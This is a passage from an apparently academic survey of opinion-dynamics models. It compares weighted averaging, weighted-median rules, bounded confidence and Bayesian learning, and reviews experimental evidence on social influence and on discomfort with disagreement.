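| 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

As α grows, the weights matter less and agent 1's best response approaches 0.7, the midpoint. This is the best response of an agent who minds only the largest gap, like the players of Caragiannis and colleagues. For any given α above 1, agent 1 covers the same share of the distance from agent 2 to agent 3, however large that distance is. The share is 1/4 at α = 2 and 1/10 at α = 1.5, so lowering the exponent to 1.5 reduces the manipulator's influence but doesn't remove it.

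Because the share is fixed, any exponent above 1 also produces ordinary averaging with different weights when an agent has two neighbours. At α = 3, agent 1 behaves exactly like a French-DeGroot agent with weights of about 0.63 and 0.37, and the three agents would agree on 0.449 instead of 0.433. An observer could detect the exponent from behaviour only if they knew the weights in advance or the agent had at least three neighbours.

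### Why agents pick the median, or copy

At α = 1 the slope of the cost at z is the total weight on opinions below z minus the total weight on opinions above it. If more than half the weight lies above, moving up lowers the cost, no matter how far away those opinions are. The agent stops when neither side has more than half the weight:

Σ_{j: x_j < z} w_ij ≤ 1/2 and Σ_{j: x_j > z} w_ij ≤ 1/2.

An opinion that meets both conditions is a weighted median. For agent 1 it is 0.4, since agent 2 alone has 3/4 of the weight.

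Agents 2 and 3 split their weight evenly between two neighbours, so every opinion between the neighbours' opinions gives them the same penalty. Mei and colleagues break such ties by choosing the median closest to the agent's present opinion. Agent 2 stays at 0.4, which lies between its neighbours' opinions of 0 and 1. Agent 3's neighbours hold 0 and 0.4, so it moves from 1 to 0.4, the nearest median. All three agents hold 0.4 after one round.

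If agent 3 ignores the others and announces 10, agents 1 and 2 stay at 0.4 permanently. The median rule protects agents from a distant opinion only while they place most of their weight elsewhere. If agent 2 gave agent 3 slightly more than half of its weight, agent 2 would move to 10 in one step and agent 1 would follow in the next.

When α is below 1, an agent's best response is always an opinion that somebody already holds. Between any two adjacent opinions, each term of the cost is concave, like a square-root curve, so their sum is too, and its lowest point is at one end of the interval. At α = 1/2, agent 1's cost is 0.194 at agent 2's opinion of 0.4, 0.458 at the old compromise of 0.55, and 0.581 at agent 3's opinion of 1. The compromise is worse than copying agent 2 because leaving exact agreement with agent 2 raises the cost a lot, while moving closer to agent 3 lowers it only a little.

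Because of the same shape, agent 1 would never discover that 0.4 is better if it started at 1 and tried only small changes, since its cost rises to 0.609 at 0.9. Xu and colleagues assume that agents find the true minimum. They also prove that if one neighbour has more than half of an agent's weight, the agent always copies that neighbour.

### Exponents above 1: agreement as before

Xu and colleagues study agents who all move at once and go only part of the way to their best response. For every α above 1, they prove that opinions converge, and that the agents reach consensus from every starting point exactly when the network has only one closed group. The condition is the same for French-DeGroot agents with positive self-weights.

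When α is above 1, a neighbour's pull on an agent shrinks to zero as their disagreement does, so neighbours who agree with the agent exert no pull, while any neighbour who disagrees exerts some. An agent at the top of the range of opinions therefore always lowers its opinion if it has even one lower neighbour, however many of its other neighbours are also at the top. The same argument ruled out lasting disagreement in the French-DeGroot game, and it doesn't require a squared penalty.

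The convergence proof contains a slip. It relies on a theorem about update rules f that preserve the order of opinions and satisfy f(kx) ≥ k f(x) for every k between 0 and 1. To check the second property, Xu and colleagues write that multiplying all opinions by k multiplies the best response by k^α. This would break the inequality when α is above 1, because k^α is then smaller than k. In fact, the penalty scales by k^α and the best response scales by k, because substituting z = ky turns Σ_j w_ij |z − k x_j|^α into k^α Σ_j w_ij |y − x_j|^α. So f(kx) = k f(x), and the theorem still applies.

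Convergence also follows from another argument, which Cheng and Mei (2026) use in *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* for groups in which some agents take averages and others take medians. If an update rule preserves order, and adding a constant to every opinion adds the same constant to every update, then one round never increases the largest gap between an agent's opinion in one set of opinions and the same agent's opinion in another. If agents move only part of the way to the update each round, this guarantees convergence. Best responses have both properties for every α of 1 or more, given the tie-breaking rule at 1. So a group of such agents converges even if its members have different exponents, as long as none is below 1.

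### Exponent 1: camps that last

At α = 1, even a neighbour who agrees with an agent influences it, because the penalty for moving away from that neighbour's opinion rises from the start at a rate equal to the neighbour's full weight. A few agreeing neighbours can therefore hold an agent in place when all its other neighbours disagree. Suppose four agents in a ring hold opinions 0, 0, 1 and 1 in order, and each splits its weight equally between its two neighbours. Each agent agrees with one neighbour and disagrees with the other, so its current opinion is a weighted median and it doesn't move. One round of averaging would have brought all four to 0.5.

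Each agent on this ring has a cost of 1/2 but would have a cost of 0 at a consensus. In the French-DeGroot game on a connected network, every agent has a cost of 0 at every equilibrium. Under the median rule, a group can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, as in the game with two messaging apps.

*Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly when disagreement can persist. A cohesive set is a set of agents who each give at least half of their weight to its members. If they all hold the same opinion, none of them will ever change it. An outsider who gives the set more than half of their weight would adopt that opinion too, and the set is maximal if there is no such outsider. When one randomly chosen agent moves at a time, the group settles in a finite number of steps with probability 1, and it reaches consensus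 from every starting point if and only if the whole group is the only maximal cohesive set.

In the standing example, agents 1 and 2 form a cohesive set, as do agents 2 and 3. Neither pair is maximal, because the third agent gives the pair all of its weight, so the three always agree. On the ring of four, any two adjacent agents form a maximal cohesive set, and each outsider gives the pair exactly half of its weight.

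Weak ties can have no effect under the median rule. Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues call a link indecisive if the weight of the neighbour at the other end can never determine which side has a majority. Agent 1's link to agent 3 is indecisive because agent 2's weight of 3/4 is always a majority by itself. If a person's weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the link to the last neighbour is also indecisive. In the French-DeGroot model a new link with a weight of 0.01 can turn lasting disagreement into consensus, while under the median rule it usually changes nothing. A group whose members all start with different opinions never agrees if there is no agent whom all the others can reach through decisive links. Agreement also never happens on some other networks, and recognising all the networks where it never happens is NP-hard in general.

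Mohr, Hjorth and Porter (2024), in *A Weighted-Median Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, simulated 2,500 agents who move part of the way to the median of their neighbours' opinions. On a ring, a double ring and a square grid, camps of connected agents with the same final opinion averaged only 2.5 to 3.2 members. They added partial movement because agents who follow the pure median rule only switch between existing opinions and never compromise.

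#### Adding a few averagers

A few averagers can break up the camps if they are in the right place. Cheng and Mei adapt the idea of a cohesive set to mixed groups. Each median agent in the set must still give it at least half of its weight, but each averager must give it all of its weight, because any outside opinion would move it. If agents retain part of their current opinion in each round, the group reaches consensus from every starting point exactly when any two such sets share a member.

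In one of Cheng and Mei's examples, five people form two communities, a pair and a trio. Everyone spreads a share q of their weight evenly over their own community, themselves included, and the rest evenly over the other. If all five use the median, consensus is certain only when q is below 1/2. If one member of the pair averages instead, consensus is certain for every q below 1, because the pair can no longer keep an opinion different from the trio's. If the averager is in the trio, consensus is certain only when q is below 3/4, since above that the trio's other two members can keep a separate opinion of their own. Cheng and Mei simulated both one-averager versions at q = 0.75 from the same 200 random starting points. The group came very close to agreement in all 200 runs with the averager in the pair, and in 129 with the averager in the trio.

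Turning a median agent into an averager can never remove a guarantee of consensus, because it can only make cohesive sets rarer, but agreement can still be slow. With the averager in the pair, the five people took about 114 rounds on average to agree at q = 0.75, compared with about 28 if all five averaged.

#### Prejudice under the median rule

If the penalty for leaving a prejudice is also an absolute distance, the prejudice acts like one more neighbour. Suppose agent 1 has a prejudice of 0. It moves all the way to 0.4 if its attachment to the prejudice is below 1/2, and stays at 0 if the attachment is above 1/2. With the squared penalties of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, it would end up in between.

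Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects*, keep the compromise by taking a weighted average of the prejudice and the median, which can also include the opinions of whole groups, such as a workplace. Opinions converge exponentially fast when every agent has some attachment to its prejudice. But for this rule to be a best response, the payoff must penalize the squared distances from the prejudice and from the median itself.

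### Exponents below 1: opinions that never settle

For α below 1, opinions can fail to converge even if agents move only part of the way to their best responses. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with six agents at α = 1/2. Agents 4, 5 and 6 are zealots with opinions 0, 2 and 3. The other three put most of their weight on the zealots and a little on one another, and each covers 60% of the distance to its best response in every round.

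Their opinions cycle. While agent 3 is near 3, agent 1's best response is 2. Once agent 1 is very close to 2, agent 2 leaves 3 and moves towards 2 as well. This makes agent 3, which was nearly indifferent between 0 and 3, move down towards 0, and agent 1 follows it to 0. Agent 1 is now so far from agent 2 that it has little influence on it, so agent 2 returns to 3. Agent 3 then moves back up, and the cycle repeats.

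The cycle continues because agent 2's best response goes back up after agent 1's opinion falls. This cannot happen with exponents of 1 or more, because a neighbour who moves down can only lower an agent's best response or leave it unchanged. Both convergence proofs depend on this.

Xu and colleagues prove that opinions converge if every agent gives more than half of its weight to one neighbour, because each agent then copies that neighbour in every round. In the standing example, only agent 1 meets this condition. They also simulated networks of 100 agents with α below 1, and most runs converged. On networks with a moderate number of random long-range links, consensus became less likely as α rose towards 1, even though a higher α strengthens the pull of distant opinions. When α is above 1, consensus is certain on any connected network with two-way links.

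### A test on guessing games

Mei and colleagues compared the median with the mean using data that Kerckhove and colleagues had collected online. Groups of six anonymous people answered 30 timed questions. In the counting games they guessed the number of dots of a certain colour in an image, and in the gauging games the percentage of the image that a colour covered. They answered each question three times and saw all six answers after each round.

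Mei and colleagues predicted each person's third answer from the six second answers, once with the median and once with the mean. They weighted all six equally, including the person's own. The counting games had 71 people and 2,130 predictions, and the gauging games had 55 people and 1,650 predictions. The table gives the median error, as a fraction of the actual answer in the counting games and as a difference between proportions in the gauging games (0.02 is two percentage points).

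| Rule | Counting games | Gauging games |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0714 | 0.0200 |
| Mean | 0.1331 | 0.0400 |
| Median with inertia | 0.0291 | 0.0086 |
| Mean with inertia | 0.0349 | 0.0100 |

The median rule's error is 46% lower than the mean rule's in the counting games and 50% lower in the gauging games. Its average error, which large misses affect more, is only about a quarter lower in both.

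The last two rows weaken the result by adding inertia, which means that each person keeps some fraction of their last answer. Mei and colleagues estimated that fraction from the first 20 questions and tested it on the remaining 10. With inertia, the median's advantage in the counting games shrinks to an error of 0.0291 against 0.0349 for the mean, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Averaging with inertia is the French-DeGroot model with a different self-weight for each person, as French and Harary intended, whereas the plain mean in the second row gives everyone a self-weight of 1/6. The French-DeGroot model with fitted self-weights makes about half the error of the plain median rule, so how much people stick to their own answers matters more than how they combine the others'.

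Mei and colleagues prefer to compare the rules without inertia because the estimated fractions are unstable. One person who took part in three experiments had values of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.98. This is a good reason to doubt that inertia is a personal trait, but the plain median rule also has some inertia built in. With six equally weighted answers, the third and fourth lowest are both medians, and the tie-breaking rule leaves the people who gave them where they are. The median rule therefore predicts that at least two people in six will repeat their answer exactly, and its prediction is exactly right whenever they do, while the mean rule predicts a change for almost everyone.

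Guesses at a number of dots are also likely to be skewed, since a wild guess can be far too high but can't go below zero. Suppose the six answers are 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 700. The medians are 100 and 110, and the mean is 200, which few people would move to. But a squared penalty on the logarithms of the answers gives about 137, so some of the mean's failure could come from the choice of scale. The median avoids this problem because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the answers, which Mei and colleagues count among its advantages. Skewness can't be the whole explanation, since the median also did better on percentages, which can't go as high as 700.

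Equal weights are a reasonable assumption for strangers, but some participants may have given less weight to answers that looked careless, which would produce results resembling a median even if the penalty were squared. The participants also had no lasting ties and were answering questions that had correct answers. Someone who only wants to be right has good reason to ignore an absurd guess, so the data provide little evidence about whether the penalty for disagreeing with a friend is proportional to the distance between opinions, its square or something else.

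Mei and colleagues also rely on simulations, in which the median rule reproduces several patterns that averaging models miss. Agreement becomes less likely in larger groups, final opinions can form several peaks, and extreme opinions survive mainly among people with little influence, in small clusters whose members listen mostly to each other. The comparison on extreme opinions puts the Friedkin-Johnsen model at a disadvantage, because Mei and colleagues assigned people's attachments to their prejudices at random. If marginal people were more attached to their prejudices, that model might produce the pattern too.

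### A penalty with a ceiling

Another way to weaken the influence of distant opinions is to make the penalty for each neighbour the smaller of (z − x_j)² and r². A neighbour whose opinion is farther than r from z then has no influence. This leads to the bounded-confidence models, in which agents average only the opinions within r of their own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version is the best known.

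Let r be 0.5 for agent 1. From its starting opinion of 0 it can hear only agent 2, so under bounded confidence it moves to 0.4. This is also its best response, with a cost of 0.0625 that comes entirely from the capped penalty for agent 3. If agent 1 starts at 0.7 instead, both neighbours are 0.3 away, so it moves to their weighted average of 0.55 and stays there, at a cost of 0.0675. Its cost would be slightly lower at 0.4, but bounded-confidence agents never drop a neighbour they can hear.

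The rule is therefore an improving move, but it may not be a best response. Averaging the neighbours within r minimises the total penalty on the assumption that each of the others still adds r². None can add more than that, so the true total never rises. The rule becomes an exact best response if the agent decides which neighbours to count before it moves, based on their distance from its present opinion.

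### Stubbornness that grows with extremity

The other squared term, the penalty for leaving one's prejudice, can change as well. Reynolds and Tudisco (2023), in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*, wanted agents with extreme opinions to be more stubborn than moderate ones. Opinions in their model are positive numbers, and large values are extreme. They keep the squared penalty for disagreement and replace the prejudice term with

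σ_i (x_i^(p+2)/(p+2) − u_i x_i²/2),

where σ_i is the strength of the stubbornness and p is a positive number. On its own, this term is smallest where x_i^p = u_i.

Suppose p = 1, σ_i = 1, and an agent has one neighbour, with weight 1, whose opinion is fixed one unit above the agent's preferred opinion. A Friedkin-Johnsen agent with equal weights would move up by 0.5 whatever opinion it preferred. Here an agent who prefers 1 moves up by 0.41, and one who prefers 4 moves up by only 0.19.

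An agent's total penalty can now have more than one local minimum, so the usual proof of a unique best response fails. Reynolds and Tudisco still prove that for symmetric weights there is only one equilibrium among positive opinions, and that agents who adjust continuously converge to it. The drawback, as with hostile ties, is that the model depends on where zero lies on the opinion scale. For example, relabelling the scale from 0–1 to 1–2 would make everybody more stubborn.

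### Only two opinions to choose from

In *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games*, Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre (2013) keep the cost function of Bindel and colleagues, with an internal belief anywhere from 0 to 1, but allow players to express only 0 or 1, as when a voter with mixed feelings must choose a party. The exponent on disagreement then has no effect, because every gap between expressed opinions is 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged. If the payoff leaves out internal beliefs, the mean and the median of the neighbors' opinions both lead to the majority's choice.

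A player picks whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to the weighted average of their belief and their neighbours' choices. If a player has a belief of 0.2 and five neighbours, and the belief and each neighbour have weight 1, the player will switch to 1 when three neighbours choose 1, since the average is then 3.2/6, or about 0.53.

Restricting the choice makes equilibrium far worse. A fully connected group whose members all believe 0 can be stuck expressing 1, as happened with plain distances on a continuous scale, so the price of anarchy is again unbounded. With squared penalties on a continuous scale, each player would gain by moving a little towards 0, but here players cannot make small moves.

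The best equilibrium is much better than the worst. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that its total penalty is at most twice the optimum, and that the optimum is an equilibrium if all weights are whole numbers. The game has an exact potential, so players who switch one at a time always reach some equilibrium. They reach it quickly if all links have the same weight, but with unequal weights the number of switches can grow exponentially with the number of players.

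## What the derivation explains and what the evidence says

One can write down a payoff that makes any rule optimal. If people always adopt the opinion of their tallest neighbour, the rule is a best response to a penalty equal to the squared distance from that neighbour's opinion. So the existence of a payoff that makes French-DeGroot averaging optimal explains very little by itself. A penalty for disagreement is more interesting than the tall-neighbour penalty because people may actually feel it, and because it yields predictions that the rule alone does not, such as the effect of making disagreement more painful. But other motives lead to the same weighted average, including some that involve no wish to agree with anybody.

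### Averaging to find the truth

Suppose that the neighbours' opinions are estimates of an unknown number, and that each equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the true value were z, the logarithm of the probability of these estimates would be, apart from a constant,

−½ Σ_j τ_ij (x_j − z)²,

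where τ_ij is the precision that agent i attributes to agent j. This is the agreement payoff with precisions in place of weights. A statistician looking for the most likely z therefore does the same calculation as someone who wants to stay close to friends. Agent 1 in the standing example moves to 0.55 if it has no information of its own and thinks agent 2's estimate three times as precise as agent 3's.

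Other payoffs in the family also correspond to statistical estimation problems. If agent i already believed that the number was near u_i, that belief adds a squared term, and the best estimate is a Friedkin-Johnsen update in which the prejudice is a prior belief. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors more common than a normal distribution does, absolute distances replace the squares and the best estimate is a weighted median.

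The statistical argument is exact only in the first round. Suppose the three people in French's line, who each count themselves and their immediate neighbours, start with equally precise estimates. After one round the middle person holds the average of all three, which is the best possible estimate. The other two should copy it in the second round, and then everybody should stop. French-DeGroot agents instead keep averaging as if each round brought new evidence, so they overcount the middle person's starting estimate, which eventually gets a weight of 3/7 instead of 1/3.

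DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. The bias gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy deserves. In the line of three, it raises the variance of the final estimate only 4% above the minimum.

DeMarzo and his co-authors also show that people's opinions on many issues end up on a single left-right scale, because the pattern of disagreement that averaging shrinks most slowly eventually dominates on every issue. This follows from the averaging rule whatever the motive, so it would also happen if people averaged only to please their friends. Finding such a scale in opinion polls would therefore not show why people average.

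### Learning about something that changes

Repetition is less of a problem if the truth keeps changing, because old information goes out of date. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018) studies people who estimate a changing value, such as the going wage in a labour market. The true value shifts by a random amount in each period. A new person at each position in the network then receives a noisy private signal, sees some of their neighbours' earlier estimates and makes one estimate. Their payoff is minus the expected squared distance between that estimate and the truth. With normal errors, the best estimate is a weighted sum of the private signal and the neighbours' past estimates. In a stationary equilibrium the weights stay the same over time, as in the French-DeGroot model.

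Here the weights are determined within the model rather than chosen by the modeller. They depend on how accurate the neighbours are and how much their errors overlap, which depends in turn on the weights the neighbours use. Suppose a newspaper knows last period's true value exactly and has a private signal about the present one. If the change in the true value between periods has variance v and the signal's error has variance s, the newspaper puts weight v/(v + s) on its signal. When both variances are 1, the weight is 1/2. If v triples, the weight rises to 3/4, whereas a fixed influence matrix would keep it at 1/2.

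The weights can be negative. In an example from Dasaratha and colleagues, members of the public follow many newspapers and have no signals of their own. Half the papers put 3/4 of their weight on their own signals and 1/4 on the previous value, while the rest split theirs equally. If the true value was 10 two periods ago and 14 one period ago, the two groups' averages are about 13 and 12. Readers can recover the 14 by doubling the first group's average and subtracting the second's. They give the less accurate second group a weight of −1 to remove old news, whereas a negative weight in the models with hostile ties represented enmity.

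This justifies averaging as a habit of fully rational people, but its assumptions are demanding. Readers must know how each group's errors are related, although they could estimate this from past data. There must also be a true value that everyone is tracking, and regular new evidence about it. Wages fit that description much better than opinions on capital punishment.

### Matching a norm

Economists who study peer effects derive the same formula without referring to beliefs or evidence. In the version Philip Ushchev and Yves Zenou analysed, each person has a preferred level of some activity, such as hours of study, and loses by departing from that level or from their friends' average. With squared losses, this gives the Friedkin-Johnsen update with hours in place of opinions. The game fits this setting most naturally because people plainly do choose how long to study.

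The evidence supports the averaging part less well. Boucher, Rendall, Ushchev and Zenou (2024) allowed the norm to be any level from that of the least active friend to that of the most active. Using data on American adolescents, they found that the plain average was the wrong norm for many activities. This tests the averaging rule but provides little evidence about the motive, since a student might follow the busiest friend out of rivalry or because that friend is the best guide to what an exam requires.

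### Telling pressure from learning

Social psychologists distinguish normative influence, the wish to be accepted or to meet expectations, from informational influence, the use of other people as evidence. One way to tell them apart is to ask people the same question twice, once in front of the group and once in private. If people conform only to avoid standing out, their private answers should be closer to their original opinions, whereas someone who has learned from the group gives the same answer both times.

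Varying what people know about each other's expertise can also separate learning from a dislike of disagreement. If people know that a neighbour drew lots to pick an answer, a learner ignores that answer, but someone who dislikes disagreement still has a reason to move towards it. In the early test of DeGroot's procedure, more certain members received more weight, which points towards learning.

The cost of disagreeing, or of being wrong, is probably the best lever. Suppose that someone's best estimate after hearing everybody is 0.2, the group's average is 0.6, and the person minimises

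κ(z − 0.2)² + (z − 0.6)²,

where κ measures what is at stake in being accurate. The best answer is 0.4 when κ is 1 and 0.3 when κ is 3. A pure learner answers 0.2 at any stake. An experimenter who raised the payment for accuracy, or the embarrassment of dissent, could therefore see how much of the movement came from pressure.

More rounds of talk are a less useful test because conformists and learners with persuasion bias both keep changing their opinions even after no new information can arrive, whereas a good statistician stops.

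### Are opinions chosen?

A best response is a choice, and it seems odd to say that people choose what they believe. Nobody can decide to believe that it is raining just to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their friends. Yet in the agreement game, agent 1 gives up an opinion of 0 and adopts 0.55 with no new reason to think it true. This objection does not apply to the learning models, where an agent reports the estimate that the evidence supports and the squared loss only describes what makes an estimate good.

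One reply is that the payoff describes expressed opinions. People do choose what to say, and models with private opinions and public statements treat speech as a choice. But then the French-DeGroot rule for beliefs no longer follows from the payoff, which is also the case in the model of Buechel and colleagues.

Anufriev and colleagues try to derive both. In each period, their agents first choose statements, weighing honesty against agreement with the statements others make at the same time. They then choose new beliefs, weighing their old beliefs against the statements they have heard. If the agents in the standing example care as much about honesty as about agreement with all the others combined, their first-period statements are the Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium opinions for an attachment of 1/2, with current beliefs in place of prejudices.

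But the minimisation problem for beliefs is identical to the one for statements, so everyone comes to believe what they have just said. The next conversation starts from those beliefs, and the group gradually converges. The process is a French-DeGroot model with different weights, in which people are influenced by others they may never have met, because each statement already takes account of other people's statements. Yet people still choose their beliefs to reduce discomfort. Anufriev and colleagues appeal to a finding in psychology that tailoring a message to an audience alters the speaker's own memory. That would be a better foundation than choice, because it happens to people when they speak.

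Another reply is that the payoff is an "as-if" description. Equations can predict a billiards player's shots even though the player does not solve them, and averaging may likewise be predictable from a payoff that nobody experiences. This is a reasonable defence of the dynamics but not of the welfare analysis. Disagreement at equilibrium causes a welfare loss only if somebody experiences it, and the size of that loss already depends on which of several equivalent payoffs one picks.

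In Banerjee and Compte's *Consensus and Disagreement* (2022), self-interested agents choose among Friedkin-Johnsen rules for combining information instead of choosing opinions. This seems closer to what people can control, since we can decide how much notice to take of a colleague but cannot pick a belief. A habit of listening may also be good or bad for the person who has it.

### Do people average?

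Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) report the largest of these experiments in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*. They ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Seven people played each game, seated apart, and each saw a drawing of the network that connected them. The experimenters chose one of two bags at random, one holding five yellow balls and two blue ones, the other two yellow and five blue. Each player received a private signal that identified the bag correctly with probability 5/7. In every round, all the players guessed the bag and then saw their neighbours' guesses. A game lasted six rounds on average, and players earned money if their guess in one randomly chosen round was right.

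The researchers designed the networks so that two kinds of player would behave differently. A DeGroot player adopts the majority guess from the last round, counting their own and their neighbours'. A Bayesian player infers the others' signals from the network and the history of guesses. The table shows how often subjects acted in ways that would never occur in a group of Bayesian players who knew the others were Bayesian too.

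| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A tight-knit set stayed stuck on a wrong guess | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A player failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A player who could deduce the majority of the signals still changed their guess | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A player reacted to a neighbour who could tell them nothing new | 93.1% | 61.4% |

In the first row, a tight-knit set is a group of people who each have more links inside the group than outside it. Once the DeGroot players in such a set agree on a guess, they keep it, as cohesive sets do under the median rule. Real villages may have many such sets. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated DeGroot players on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with 60% of first signals correct, an average of 20% to 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer.

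They also estimated the mix of the two types that best fit each sample. The estimated share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers (standard error 13 points) and 50% among the students (standard error 18). When they modelled each player's decisions separately instead of the whole group's path, the students' share was 40% with a standard error of 27, so by that method it is uncertain whether the students included any Bayesians at all. The first row for the students is based on only 33 cases. Education is an obvious explanation for the difference between the samples, but the villagers and students differed in many other ways.

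Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, found an error in the theory behind the second row. A Bayesian need not copy a better-informed neighbour if new information can reach both of them at the same time through someone else, because copying means acting on that information a round late. The correction changes the right behaviour for one position in one of the three networks, and they report that it does not change the experimental results.

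This experiment tests only a coarse version of the rule. With two possible guesses, the mean and the median coincide, so the data can't show which one people use. The researchers paid subjects for accuracy and not for agreement, yet most villagers behaved like DeGroot players. Something like averaging can therefore appear without a taste for agreement, and the difficulty of Bayesian reasoning may be enough to produce it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that a computer taking one second to solve their game for seven Bayesians who never err would need about 377 million years if the players allowed for one another's mistakes.

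In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015), people reported numbers, which makes it a closer test of averaging. Groups of four estimated a target number. Each person began with a private signal, equal to the target plus a random error, then sent estimates through a known network for 16 periods. Each group did this four times, with a new target each time. The payment in euro cents was 400 minus half the squared distance from the target, so here too nobody was paid for agreeing.

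In one network the four sat in a circle, and both perfect reasoning and simple averaging lead to equal weights on the four signals. In the other, person 1 listened only to person 4, and everyone else listened to person 1. Perfect reasoners would still give each signal 25%. If people average with equal weights, including their own last estimate, the signals of persons 1 to 4 should end up with weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Person 4's signal gets a large weight because person 1, whom everyone else listens to, listens to person 4. These uneven weights raise the variance of the group's final estimate by about a quarter compared with equal weights.

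Brandts and colleagues found that estimates in the circle moved towards equal weights, while those in the other network moved towards the uneven weights. As the groups gained experience, their weights came to match the prediction closely, so practice did not teach them to correct for repetition. An independent experiment had suggested that people gain influence by listening to many others rather than by having many listeners. Brandts and colleagues reran its network with new subjects, and persuasion bias again accounted for the results. Like the bag game, their experiment supports the rule when people are trying to be accurate.

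Friedkin, Francesco Bullo and their co-workers have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on face-to-face discussion. In their usual design, groups of four write down their opinions privately, talk, and write down their opinions again. Each person then divides 100 chips among the members, including themselves, to show how much each one influenced their final view. The chip allocations give the influence matrix, and each person's attachment to their initial opinion is set from their self-weight, so there are no parameters to fit. The researchers report that the predicted final opinions track the real ones well.

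A strength of this test is that it uses everyday conversation without paying people for accuracy. Its weakness is that people hand out the chips after the discussion. Those who notice that they have moved towards someone will naturally credit that person with influence, so some of the fit may come from the measurement. The experiments also do not show why people assign influence, because a person might give chips to a colleague who was persuasive or to one who was hard to contradict.

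### Does disagreement hurt?

The agreement game assumes that people find disagreement unpleasant. *Cognitive Dissonance in Groups* (Matz and Wood, 2005) reports three studies that directly test only this assumption. In the first, 189 students gave their views on issues such as gun control. Each student then saw the supposed views of the rest of their group on an issue where the student held an extreme position. These views were either all on the student's side or all on the opposite side. Some students expected no contact with the group, some a discussion, and some to have to reach a consensus. They then rated their discomfort on a scale from 1 to 7.

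| | No contact | Discussion | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others agreed | 2.28 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Others disagreed | 2.63 | 3.30 | 3.43 |

Disagreement raised the students' discomfort overall but left their other feelings, such as guilt or happiness, about the same. The increase was small and not significant for those who expected no contact, which suggests that part of the discomfort came from the prospect of an argument. However, 57% of those expecting a discussion or a consensus said they would take exactly the same position in it as before, and the average shift was less than one point on a nine-point scale. Shifts were no larger among students whose group disagreed with them. An agent with no attachment to a prejudice would have moved right across the scale, so if these students had the game's payoff, their attachments must have been very strong. They may also have wanted to hear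 the others' arguments first.

The second study put each of 48 students on a mock jury whose other members supposedly all disagreed with them. Discomfort averaged 3.58 in the basic condition and 2.45 in two others, one where students believed that the experimenters had assigned them their position and one where they first wrote about times when they had shown a quality they valued in themselves. Matz and Wood take this as evidence that the discomfort is cognitive dissonance and not fear of a quarrel, since students in all three conditions still expected to face the others. The result is hard to reconcile with the payoff, which depends only on how far apart opinions are, because students who faced the same opposition felt different amounts of discomfort. The studies also cannot show whether discomfort grows with the square of the gap, since they compared agreement with disagreement without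 varying the size of the gap in steps.

In the third study, 181 students on a similar jury first learned that the others disagreed with them. The experimenters then led them to change their own verdict, to believe that they had persuaded the others, or to move to another jury. This produced agreement for half the students, and their discomfort fell by about 0.9 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 among those who still faced disagreement. All three routes to agreement reduced discomfort about equally, but students felt happier only if they had persuaded the others or moved to a group that agreed with them.

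In the agreement game, agents can change only their own opinions. Someone who dislikes disagreement might well argue or leave instead, if they can, and the models in which agents choose their neighbours cover only leaving. The study also shows how reluctant people can be to give way, since 31 of the 78 students in the yielding condition kept their verdict even after the experimenters gave them a faded copy of the arguments for their own side and a new legal analysis for the other. Matz and Wood left these 31 out of the main analysis, with virtually no effect on the results. They note that their design did not test whether people would try to reach agreement of their own accord.
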